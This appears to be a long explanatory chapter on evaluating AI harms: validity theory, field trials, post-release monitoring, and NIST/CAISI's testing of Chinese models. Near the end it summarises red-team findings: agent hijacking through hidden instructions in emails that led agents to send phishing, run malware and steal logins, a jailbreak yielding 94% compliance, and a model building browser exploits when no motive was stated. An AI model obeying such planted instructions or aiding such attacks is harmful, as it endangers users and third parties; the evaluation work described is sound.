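*Content validity* requires the definition to include the important parts of the concept and the instrument to follow the definition. A tester working on medical advice could ask dentists, pharmacists and people who have treated themselves to look for gaps. They might notice that the supply definition misses false reassurance, since a chatbot that tells the woman her swelling will go down by itself has not given her a drug. Yu and colleagues found a different gap in most of the safety benchmarks they reviewed. Of these, 143 rely on single exchanges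 and so miss failures like those that appeared in TAF-MED only after follow-up messages.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with other tests of the same concept. The tester could run several chatbots through two tests of harmful medical advice, written by different teams, and check whether the chatbots rank in roughly the same order on both. If the orders differ, either test could be flawed, or the teams may have meant different things by "harmful".

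*Discriminant validity* requires that scores do not closely track a concept the test is not meant to measure. If the chatbots that refuse dangerous requests most often also refuse harmless questions about antibiotics most often, the test may be measuring a general tendency to refuse.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared convergent and discriminant evidence for ten categories of harm, using a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. If a category means the same thing across benchmarks, model rankings for that harm should agree more across benchmarks than rankings for different harms agree within one benchmark. For fraud, the rankings correlated at 0.84 across benchmarks, just above the 0.81 between fraud and other harms within a benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's privacy ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. Only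 four of the ten categories passed, all narrowly, and none of the ten was medical advice.

The criterion is a demanding one for these models. Three of the 13 were versions that someone had altered to stop them refusing, and such models can be expected to do badly on every kind of harm, which pushes up the correlations between categories. It should push up the correlations between benchmarks as well, though, which makes the 0.29 for privacy look worse. (Whether different harms belong in a single safety score is a further question.)

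*Predictive validity* would require a link between test scores and events outside the test. For example, chatbots with worse scores might lead to more calls to poison centres per million users. To check this, the centres would have to ask callers which chatbot they had consulted.

*Consequential validity* covers the effects of using the test. If developers trained chatbots to score well under the supply definition, the chatbots might stop discussing medicines with anyone, including people far from a clinic. Wallach and colleagues raise a similar worry about demeaning text. A company that used its measure to suppress such text might also block replies to members of the demeaned groups who want help writing about their lives.

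### Four theories of validity

This list of evidence grew out of a long argument among psychologists about what validity is. The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). An employer can check a test of job skills against later performance at work, but no single outcome is a good enough standard for an attribute such as anxiety, so psychologists have to look at a pattern of results.

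They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, at 0.45, and with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking, at 0.55. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

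Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observations a *nomological network*. Results support a test if they fit the network, so people with different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Suppose one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility. A study that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. The two testers of the abscess reply are in the same position.

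Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that construct validity is the only kind, and that the other "validities" are lines of evidence for it. His much-cited 1989 definition makes validity a judgement about how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it. In a later article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he identifies two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of its construct, as the supply definition leaves out false reassurance, or it can measure something irrelevant, such as sensitivity to the word "antibiotic".

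Messick is often cited as the source of "consequential validity", but he warned against treating it as a separate type of validity. He argued that a bad consequence is a measurement problem only when it comes from a flaw in the test. If a sound test showed that a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice, and rural patients then lost access to it, their loss would be a problem of social policy.

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) offers something closer to a procedure, in which testers state what they want to conclude from a score, list the inferences that lead there, and look for evidence for each. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, summarises these inferences as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For the antibiotics chatbot, graders turn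 200 replies into a failure rate, the tester generalises from that rate to similar prompts, then extrapolates to the advice patients will get, and the company decides whether to release the product. The confidence interval in the previous section supports only the generalisation. If the tester claims only a failure rate on those 200 prompts, only the scoring has to be sound.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, sets out the argument at length. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning rise and fall together because the same electrical discharge produces both, yet an instrument that measures one does not measure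 the other. Even a perfect correlation cannot make a test valid. A loose network also cannot single out one attribute, since many things besides intelligence go with more general knowledge and less crime. Borsboom calls the search for evidence "validation" and reserves "validity" for what researchers are trying to establish, the fact that the test measures the attribute.

### What the disagreement changes for AI testers

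The field that AI testers are told to borrow from therefore has no single account of validity, and testers would do different work depending on which account they followed. Suppose a chatbot does well on TAF-MED and its maker concludes that it is cautious about dangerous self-treatment. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would check how it does on other tests whose results should correlate with caution. A follower of Borsboom and colleagues would look for the process that produces the refusals, perhaps by changing the model's training and seeing whether the score changes. A follower of Kane would ask how the maker plans to use the conclusion before deciding how much evidence it needs. If the chatbot refused only because it recognised certain drug names, it might still do well on other tests that mention the same drugs, but studying the process could reveal why it refused.

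Wallach and colleagues' framework allows a concept either to cause what testers observe or to be defined by it. Borsboom would count only the first as measurement. He calls the second *indexing*, and gives the example of socio-economic status, which researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood, choosing the ingredients by convention and usefulness. By this reasoning, the share of replies that contain a drug or a dose is an index, whereas a chatbot's caution is an attribute that should explain its replies. Testers can report the share without entering the dispute over hidden attributes, but they need more evidence if they call the chatbot cautious, because that assumes such an attribute exists.

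*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks* looks for a middle way.

The paper sides with Cronbach and Meehl, as the rest of its title, *Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), suggests, because a network can give a term like "reasoning" a meaning without assuming that a real attribute lies behind it. But Borsboom complained that psychology had only sketches of such networks, and theories about which traits of a language model go together are probably even less developed.

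The word "valid" can mislead because specialists disagree about what it should cover. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that it covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose, and he wants to separate them. Shepard (2016) objects that specialists have taught policy-makers and courts to apply the word to high-stakes uses and can't withdraw it. Suppose TAF-MED accurately measures how often chatbots supply drugs but is a bad basis for choosing a chatbot for a remote clinic. Cizek could call the interpretation valid and the use unjustified, while Shepard would say that the test is not valid for that use. A buyer who reads that a benchmark is "valid" needs to know which sense its makers meant.

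### Can the method work for AI?

Defining and validating a concept takes time, and developers release new models every few months. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting the field to adopt their framework will take a lot of work, but say that testers who already think about their assumptions should find it easy to write them down. That is a little optimistic. Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* praises Kane's approach as practical, but warns that its complexity can overwhelm people and stop them from doing validity studies at all. Even in psychology, Borsboom (2006) found that formal models of measurement had barely entered mainstream testing, despite the advice of the field's own specialists.

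A better reply is that a definition stays usable when models change. Testers can apply the supply definition to next year's chatbots without rewriting it, although they will need to check the grader again. AI can also do some of the work. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, note that a language model can easily draft many rival definitions of a concept and help measure what each implies. It can't determine which definition answers the researchers' question, so they still have to do that slower work themselves.

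Another objection is that theories built for human tests may not transfer to models. Wallach and colleagues agree that testers should not simply give models tests designed for humans. They want testers to borrow the process of defining and checking, which is not specific to people. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate it with the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, then found that a column of mercury gave more consistent results, and eventually had a theory that explained why.

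The statistics transfer less well than the process. Psychologists can test thousands of different people, whereas Khan and Hadfield-Menell had 13 models, most of them modified versions of existing ones. Correlations across so few related models are weak evidence. But AI testers, unlike psychologists, can copy their subject, retrain one copy to be more cautious, and see whether its score changes while everything else stays the same. The causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for may therefore be easier to get for a chatbot than for a person.

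The hardest objection to answer is that a definition can be precise and still disputed. Graders could agree perfectly on which replies contain a dose, and physicians could still deny that those replies are the harmful ones. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this, writing that anyone who rejects the test-maker's theory can't accept the test-maker's validation either and must validate the test again under their own definition of the construct.

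Testers can report results under both definitions. A reply that recommends a dangerous dose without a warning is harmful under either, so a chatbot that often gives such replies does badly under both. Where the definitions give different verdicts, as they do for the abscess reply, readers can see that the result depends on which definition is used. A regulator who needs a single pass mark still has to choose one, and more testing cannot settle that choice.

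## The impact case: study what happens to people who use the system

Two emergency physicians applying the outcome definition have to predict what the woman with the abscess will do after reading the chatbot's reply. Researchers who take the impact approach instead give such replies to people, or follow people who already get them, and record what happens next.

They argue that harm is sociotechnical. A correct reply can lead to harm if the woman stops reading after the dose, or if she never mentioned that she is allergic to penicillin, and a dangerous reply can cause no harm because the pharmacist won't sell her the drug. In each case, a tester who graded only the replies would misjudge whether she was harmed. More careful grading would not help, because the replies don't contain the missing information.

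Weidinger and colleagues use an idea from system safety to explain why testing one component at a time is not enough. Engineers developed component testing in industries that handle hazardous materials, where processes are tightly constrained. It fails where people and software interact freely, because parts that each work as designed can still cause an accident together. The study by Bean and colleagues fits this pattern, since the models did far better alone than people did when using them.

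### Three layers of evidence

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 that testers gather evidence at three layers. The *capability* layer covers the system itself, including its training data, filters and replies. For the medicines chatbot, a tester could measure how often it gives a dose, and whether its advice gets worse in Hausa or Bengali. The *human interaction* layer covers what people ask the system, what they do with the answers, and whether it works better for some of them than for others. Some effects at this layer build up too slowly for an hour-long test to detect. For example, a person who got good advice about a headache may check the chatbot's advice less carefully when a tooth starts to hurt.

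The *systemic impact* layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. Weidinger and colleagues note that effects too small to detect in individual users can become visible at this scale. If a chatbot's advice leads people to take unnecessary antibiotics, one extra course makes almost no difference, but a million might noticeably increase resistant bacteria, which can infect people who have never used a chatbot.

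Researchers can study the layers in any order or all at once, and the boundaries between them are loose. A red-teamer who gets the chatbot to give a dose has tested its capability, but the hour she needed is evidence about human interaction, because it shows how much effort misuse takes. The framework doesn't specify how much weight each kind of evidence should get. If an update makes the chatbot give fewer bad doses but keeps more people away from the dentist, someone still has to decide whether the chatbot has become safer.

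Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most examined capability, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. The collection is now three years old and was never complete, so it is better evidence of the field's early work than of its current work.

### Watching, asking and monitoring

In a field test of the medicines chatbot, researchers might recruit 60 adults who have treated a toothache themselves, describe the woman's symptoms to them, and let them question the chatbot for as long as they like. The conversations would show why people don't get good advice or don't follow it. They might leave out the swelling, ask only about the dose, or mistake "go to hospital today" for a standard disclaimer, and a developer could respond to any of these problems. But the participants would not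 have the symptoms themselves, and people in pain may choose differently. Weidinger and colleagues recommend also studying systems where people really use them, such as hospitals, because real use often departs from what the designers intended. Such studies are more realistic, but researchers have less control over them.

Interviews are a better way to learn why someone acted as she did. A record of the conversation would not show that the woman avoids her dentist because she owes him money. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how access to AI changes what people can do, and heard about difficulties that published papers often leave out. However, they had approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 worked for an AI company. Interviews like these can reveal a problem but not how common it is. A survey of a random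 sample can estimate that, although people forget things and may not admit to buying antibiotics illegally.

Field tests and interviews reach dozens or hundreds of people, while a company that monitors its chatbot can cover millions of conversations. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, use "monitoring" for any measurement of a system after its release. They drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and sorted monitoring by its target:

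| Type of monitoring | What it could check for the medicines chatbot |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether its advice has got worse since the last update |
| Operational | Whether it stays available when many people use it |
| Human factors | Whether users understand its warnings |
| Security | Whether people are getting round its rules |
| Compliance | Whether it follows the law on medical advice |
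| Large-scale impacts | Whether people are better off for using it |

Most of this is hard to measure because logs don't record what happens after a conversation ends. Rao and colleagues report that logs also don't reliably show what a user intends, so a nurse, a novelist and the woman with the abscess may look alike. Companies often don't know whether a user is a child or a doctor. They could ask users, but a workshop participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Matching conversations to health records would show who came to harm, but it would seriously compromise privacy.

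Reports of incidents fill part of the gap, though workshop participants complained that monitoring of incidents depends heavily on news coverage. A man who poisons himself with sodium bromide makes the news, and someone who loses a tooth after a week on the wrong antibiotic does not. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, still lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". NASA has been updating its own communications since an executive order on super intelligence in September 2026, according to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a page since revised.)

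Even a complete record of users would not show what they would have done without the chatbot. If 2% of users who ask it about toothache end up in hospital, the figure might have been 1% or 4% without it.

### A trial of the medicines chatbot

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison. Researchers randomly choose which people get access to the chatbot, so the groups with and without it differ at the start only by chance. If their results then differ by more than chance would explain, access to the chatbot is the likely cause. AI researchers often call such trials *human uplift studies*, a name that Paskov and colleagues consider misleading because access to AI does not always improve people's performance.

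The participants could be adults with toothache who have not arranged to see anyone about it. A nurse would screen them and send anyone with facial swelling, fever or trouble swallowing straight to care, which would exclude the woman with the abscess. Researchers would learn what people choose to do when the pain starts, but would have to study the more dangerous cases with written scenarios.

One group would get the chatbot, and the other would use whatever they normally use, apart from chatbots. This comparison would show whether people are better off with the chatbot than with their usual sources. Testing whether the chatbot could replace a triage nurse would require comparing it with one. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers choose very different comparisons, from basic internet search to human experts, so two trials of the same chatbot could reach opposite conclusions and both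 be right. The researchers running this trial would also have to decide whether to block the AI-written answers that now appear in web searches.

The main outcome would be whether a participant followed an unsafe course within seven days, either by taking a prescription-only drug that nobody had prescribed or by failing to seek care that two dentists consider necessary. The dentists would read each participant's account and medical records without knowing which group the person was in.

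To calculate how many people they need, researchers can use a standard formula:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares who follow an unsafe course. The value of z₁ depends on the threshold for calling a difference significant. Researchers usually require that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The value of z₂ depends on how likely they want to be to detect a real difference. Suppose 20% of the comparison group follow an unsafe course, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. At the usual threshold, they need 1,091 people per group, or about 2,200 in all.

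*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That raises the total number of participants needed to about 3,700, or about 4,400 if 15% drop out. Few trials come close to that size. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 to almost 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. With 110 participants and the usual 5% threshold, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if it went from 20% to about 44%, so finding no significant difference would provide little reassurance.

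A third group could help settle the dispute over what counts as harmful advice. This group would use a chatbot that names no drugs and only directs people to care, while the other chatbot would name the drug and add a warning. The researchers should compare the two by counting complications or days of pain. Counting unsafe courses would favour the chatbot that names no drugs, because the definition of an unsafe course includes taking an unprescribed drug.

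### What could spoil the result

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that a chatbot can change the task itself. A participant without a chatbot has to find information and judge it, while one with a chatbot has to describe her symptoms well and decide whether to believe the answer. If the dentists graded written plans, the chatbot could write a fluent plan that its user neither understood nor followed, and the scores would rise without any gain in her judgement. Counting what people do avoids most of this problem, but chatbot users may still pick up clinical terms and give accounts that impress the dentists, so pharmacy and medical records would be a useful check.

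People in the comparison group may also use a chatbot. This is less of a problem in drug trials, where participants usually can't get the drug elsewhere. If a fifth of the comparison group used a chatbot and were affected in the same way, the gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to 4, and the trial would need about 5,900 people instead of 3,700. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending people restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty at the end so that participants can admit to breaking the rules. Excluding those who confess is risky because the people who sought out a chatbot may have been the ones in the most pain. It is safer to compare the groups as randomly assigned and report the confessions alongside.

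Effects can also spread from one group to the other. A participant may pass on the chatbot's advice to her sister, who is in the comparison group. Antibiotic resistance is a more extreme case. Resistant bacteria would reach both groups, so a trial that assigns individuals could find no difference even if the harm were great. Researchers could assign whole towns instead, but neighbours resemble each other, so each extra participant from a town would add less information, the same design effect that applies to similar prompts.

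The chatbot may change during the study. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more requests, though its name had stayed the same. If an update reaches everyone in the chatbot group at once, the trial measures the effect of a changing product, and if it reaches only some of them, the group receives different treatments. A developer can prevent both problems by keeping one version available until the trial ends.

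Participants will also know whether they have a chatbot, and someone who expects good advice may follow it more readily. This expectation distorts the results for researchers who want to isolate the quality of the advice, but it is part of the effect for a health ministry that wants to know what happens when the public gets access.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating results without claiming too much. For this trial, the researchers might report that access to one version of the chatbot, compared with people's usual sources, raised the share of unsafe courses by 5 percentage points over seven days, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 7.7. They would add that the participants were adults in one city who had toothache and no danger signs. A headline saying that the chatbot harms patients would omit nearly all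 of these details.

### Objections

The developer will probably have replaced the chatbot by the time researchers have recruited 4,400 people with toothache for a trial. Some of the delay is administrative. A participant in the NIST workshops said that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the rules on human subjects. Keeping one version available prevents the chatbot from changing during the trial, but it doesn't make the results any more current.

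How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on the question. A chatbot's exact failure rate will soon be out of date, but the way people react to a warning that comes after a dose may stay the same through several models. Developers can also save time by using their own releases as trials. They often give an update to some users before others, and if the order is unrelated to who the users are, they can compare the two groups with little extra work. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers make too little use of this method. It can compare an old version with a new one, but not a chatbot with no chatbot. Users also change. Another interviewee warned that people will be more practised with AI six months later, so even the longer-lasting findings need occasional checks.

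Critics can also argue that trials can go wrong in so many ways that researchers will rarely isolate the chatbot's effect. Some of these problems are manageable because they bias the result in a predictable direction. For example, if people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot, its effect will usually look smaller than it is. Expectations are harder to allow for because they can bias the result either way. But the alternative, a benchmark, gives a precise failure rate without measuring the effect on people, so researchers still have to guess how much harm the failures cause.

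The objection about rare catastrophes is stronger. Suppose one person in 1,000 with toothache would normally end up in hospital, and the chatbot doubled that rate. Even with the 5% threshold, researchers would need about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the danger is that a chatbot helps someone build a biological weapon, no sample would be large enough, and nobody could run the trial anyway.

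Researchers can instead study steps on the way to a catastrophe, for instance by giving novices a harmless laboratory task with or without AI. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed looked at misuse by attackers. But volunteers differ from terrorists, and AI that gives them no advantage on one route may still help on another. Guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft open for comment until February 2027. Capability tests such as Zero Energy remain the better early warning for dangers of this kind.

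Finally, a result may hold in only one setting. A trial in a city with an emergency dental clinic is weak evidence about a village where the pharmacy sells antibiotics to anyone. This is no reason to prefer benchmarks, whose results also depend on the prompts and settings used, but repeating a trial elsewhere costs far more than adding prompts to a benchmark. Important findings still justify repeating the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when social and behavioural scientists repeat a study, the effect is typically less than half its original size.

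### The trade-off with benchmarks

| | Benchmark | Field test or trial | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days to run, once built | Often weeks or months | Continuous, but too late to prevent the first harms |
| Cost | Low per run, sometimes high to build | High, and due again for each new model | High for a widely used system |
| Control | High | Moderate, since people break the rules | Low |
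| Realism | Low | Moderate to high | High, but usually blind to what users do next |
| Coverage | Many models and topics, mostly known dangers | A few questions, in one group and setting | Most use of the system, including rare events |

An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers sometimes ask why a study did not include some other model. Researchers could rerun a benchmark on that model, but a trial would need new participants. No developer can run a trial for every update, so most routine testing will have to use benchmarks. Trials are more useful for checking whether a benchmark counts the right failures. If the toothache trial found that most unsafe courses began when people stopped reading at the dose, the developer could add a benchmark item that fails any reply with the warning at the end, and run it on every later version.

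## What the United States tests, and who does the testing

Two parts of NIST test AI systems for the US government. CAISI evaluates the most advanced American and Chinese models, mainly for capabilities relevant to national security, such as breaking into computers. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) has a broader role. It runs ARIA and also GenAI, a set of evaluations covering text, images, video, code and deepfakes.

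In March, NIST (2026) presented the aims of both groups to its outside advisers in its *Artificial Intelligence Update*. ITL wants to change how people measure whether an AI system is trustworthy. CAISI's five aims, none of which mentions safety, include spreading AI through the American economy, tracking competition with China and supporting "secure deployment".

The two groups are not divided by approach. CAISI does most of its testing with benchmarks and simulated attacks, but it also produced AI 800-4, the report on monitoring systems after release. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, rather than CAISI, runs the July 2026 benchmark programme with unseen test data. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, calls this programme the AI Technology Evaluation.

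### From safety institute to standards centre

CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute when it announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and mandate on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would instead "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

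The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can reproduce on demand, such as a simulated break-in. If a chatbot's advice on antibiotics slowly increased the number of resistant bacteria, that would be a harm, but nobody could demonstrate it before release.

Under the same mandate, CAISI looks for backdoors in foreign systems, assesses international competition and opposes what the department calls burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Because CAISI promotes American AI while comparing it with Chinese AI, it has an interest in the results, which is a reason to look closely at its choice of tests.

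The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions, over 25 of which name NIST. One, as quoted by NIST, recommends that the agency revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

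Once these references are deleted, an organisation that takes its list of risks from the framework may no longer think of the harms, though anyone can still test for them. Several are harms to society or the environment, and Weidinger and colleagues found that few testers examined those anyway.

One form of misinformation remains part of NIST's work, because the plan asks it to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The plan also recommends measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, which applies the impact approach to benefits instead of harms.

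The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026. Morales (2026), in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, reported the president's instruction on 30 September. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of its published work carries the earlier name.

### How CAISI ranked a Chinese model

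In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026) put the model about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures, from a different set of benchmarks that it had chosen, suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by DeepSeek V4 and two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

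| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
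| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

To combine the scores, CAISI gave each model an ability rating and each task a difficulty rating, much as AI 800-3 does in its simplest form. Every 200 points of ability roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

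DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within five points on two more. Its overall score was lower, at 800 against 999, because it trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so hacking and abstract reasoning count for two-fifths of the total, while the three mathematics tests, on which all the models in the table score above 90%, together count for one-fifth. In a simple average of the percentages, Opus 4.6 leads by almost 8 points if the fields count equally and by about 5 if the benchmarks do.

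CAISI has a good defense against any suspicion that it picked tests to suit its conclusion. It settled on its benchmarks before seeing the results. It built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on the questions, and only a few outsiders may have seen the version of ARC-AGI-2 that it used. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably did not set the model up badly.

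But keeping a benchmark private makes it harder to criticise. PortBench, which is private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 did much worse on it than on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software. DeepSeek may have trained on the public questions, or the model may be worse at translating programs, and outsiders who can't see PortBench have little way to find out. The hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on some of the tasks and inferred its results on the rest.

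In CAISI's evaluation, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met CAISI's conditions for comparison. CAISI published the result despite its mandate to promote American AI.

### Refusals, hijacking and political claims

The DeepSeek V4 evaluation covered only capability and cost. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced an earlier evaluation that also tested security. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In a simulated workspace, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions.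 Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get round a model's rules. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. No reasonable change to what counts as an answer would close that gap.

The test of political claims is easier to dispute. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The announcement gives only this ratio, so readers can't tell whether the models repeated such narratives often or rarely. Someone also had to decide which claims were the party's and which of those were misleading. The test measures only one kind of political bias, since a model that repeated another government's propaganda would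 not score worse.

Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one foreign company.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model, shows how much a safeguard test depends on the wording of the requests. CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak. It refused none of ten other tasks, which involved building working attacks on V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, but had no openly malicious purpose.

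A tester who ran only the first set would call the model cautious, but the second set suggests that it will help an attacker who doesn't mention a motive. Ten tasks are a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would accept all ten about 6% of the time. Still, the two results differ so much that the framing of the request probably explains much of the difference.

Fixed benchmarks also often make models look more secure than they would be against an attacker who adapts, and CAISI's hijacking tests address this weakness. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out against these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test used only one attacker task and one route of attack, so it provides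 little evidence about other routes.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI didn't grade whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer counted against the model as much as a detailed right one.

The comparison also mixes the effects of training with those of outside filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with the filters used in their public versions. An attacker would face the same difference, so the comparison is a fair test of which product is easier to misuse. It is weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained its model. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can also remove its refusals, which CAISI did not try to do in its tests.

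FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the centre's latest benchmark, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the company Scale AI. The questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, have both harmless and harmful uses. About 30 leading models typically answered half of them correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models that recognised a question as dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

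Scale's research lead said the team wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice. A set of questions tests what the model would tell the novice, but not what the novice could do with the answer.

### Questions about validity and use

Researchers at CAISI have written about many of these problems. Keller and colleagues warn that a developer may claim that a model can reason mathematically when the benchmark measured only its accuracy on mathematics problems. They list open questions, including how to establish construct validity and how well tests before release predict risks and impacts afterwards. They also want better ways to measure what AI changes in the world over time, such as whether it helps people carry out realistic biology experiments.

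Another question is how to involve users, specialists and the public, whom researchers and developers seldom consult when they evaluate AI. Because its agenda includes such questions, CAISI isn't a purely engineering body, even though its model reports rely on benchmarks and simulated attacks. Keller and colleagues justify consulting these people by describing them as stakeholders "in the success of American AI", a description that fits a hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot better than a patient whom the chatbot has harmed.

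Government purchasing gives CAISI a chance to study AI in use. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced an agreement in March with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. CAISI will help GSA evaluate AI systems as people use them for real work on USAi, a platform where agencies try out and buy AI. They also plan to develop tools to measure performance after deployment. The results could have consequences without new regulation, because an agency that found its staff making more mistakes with a chatbot could stop using it.

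NIST has also drafted a method for organisations that want to design their own tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It published the draft in August and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and builds an assessment out of several tests, which NIST calls "events".

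*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages as "articulate and organise", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesise and interrogate". A hospital considering the medicines chatbot might begin by asking whether patients who use it seek care too late. It would then define "too late" and choose its tests, perhaps a benchmark and a field test. After running them, it would work out what the results support. This is close to the sequence that Wallach and colleagues recommend, and the thing being measured is the impact on patients.

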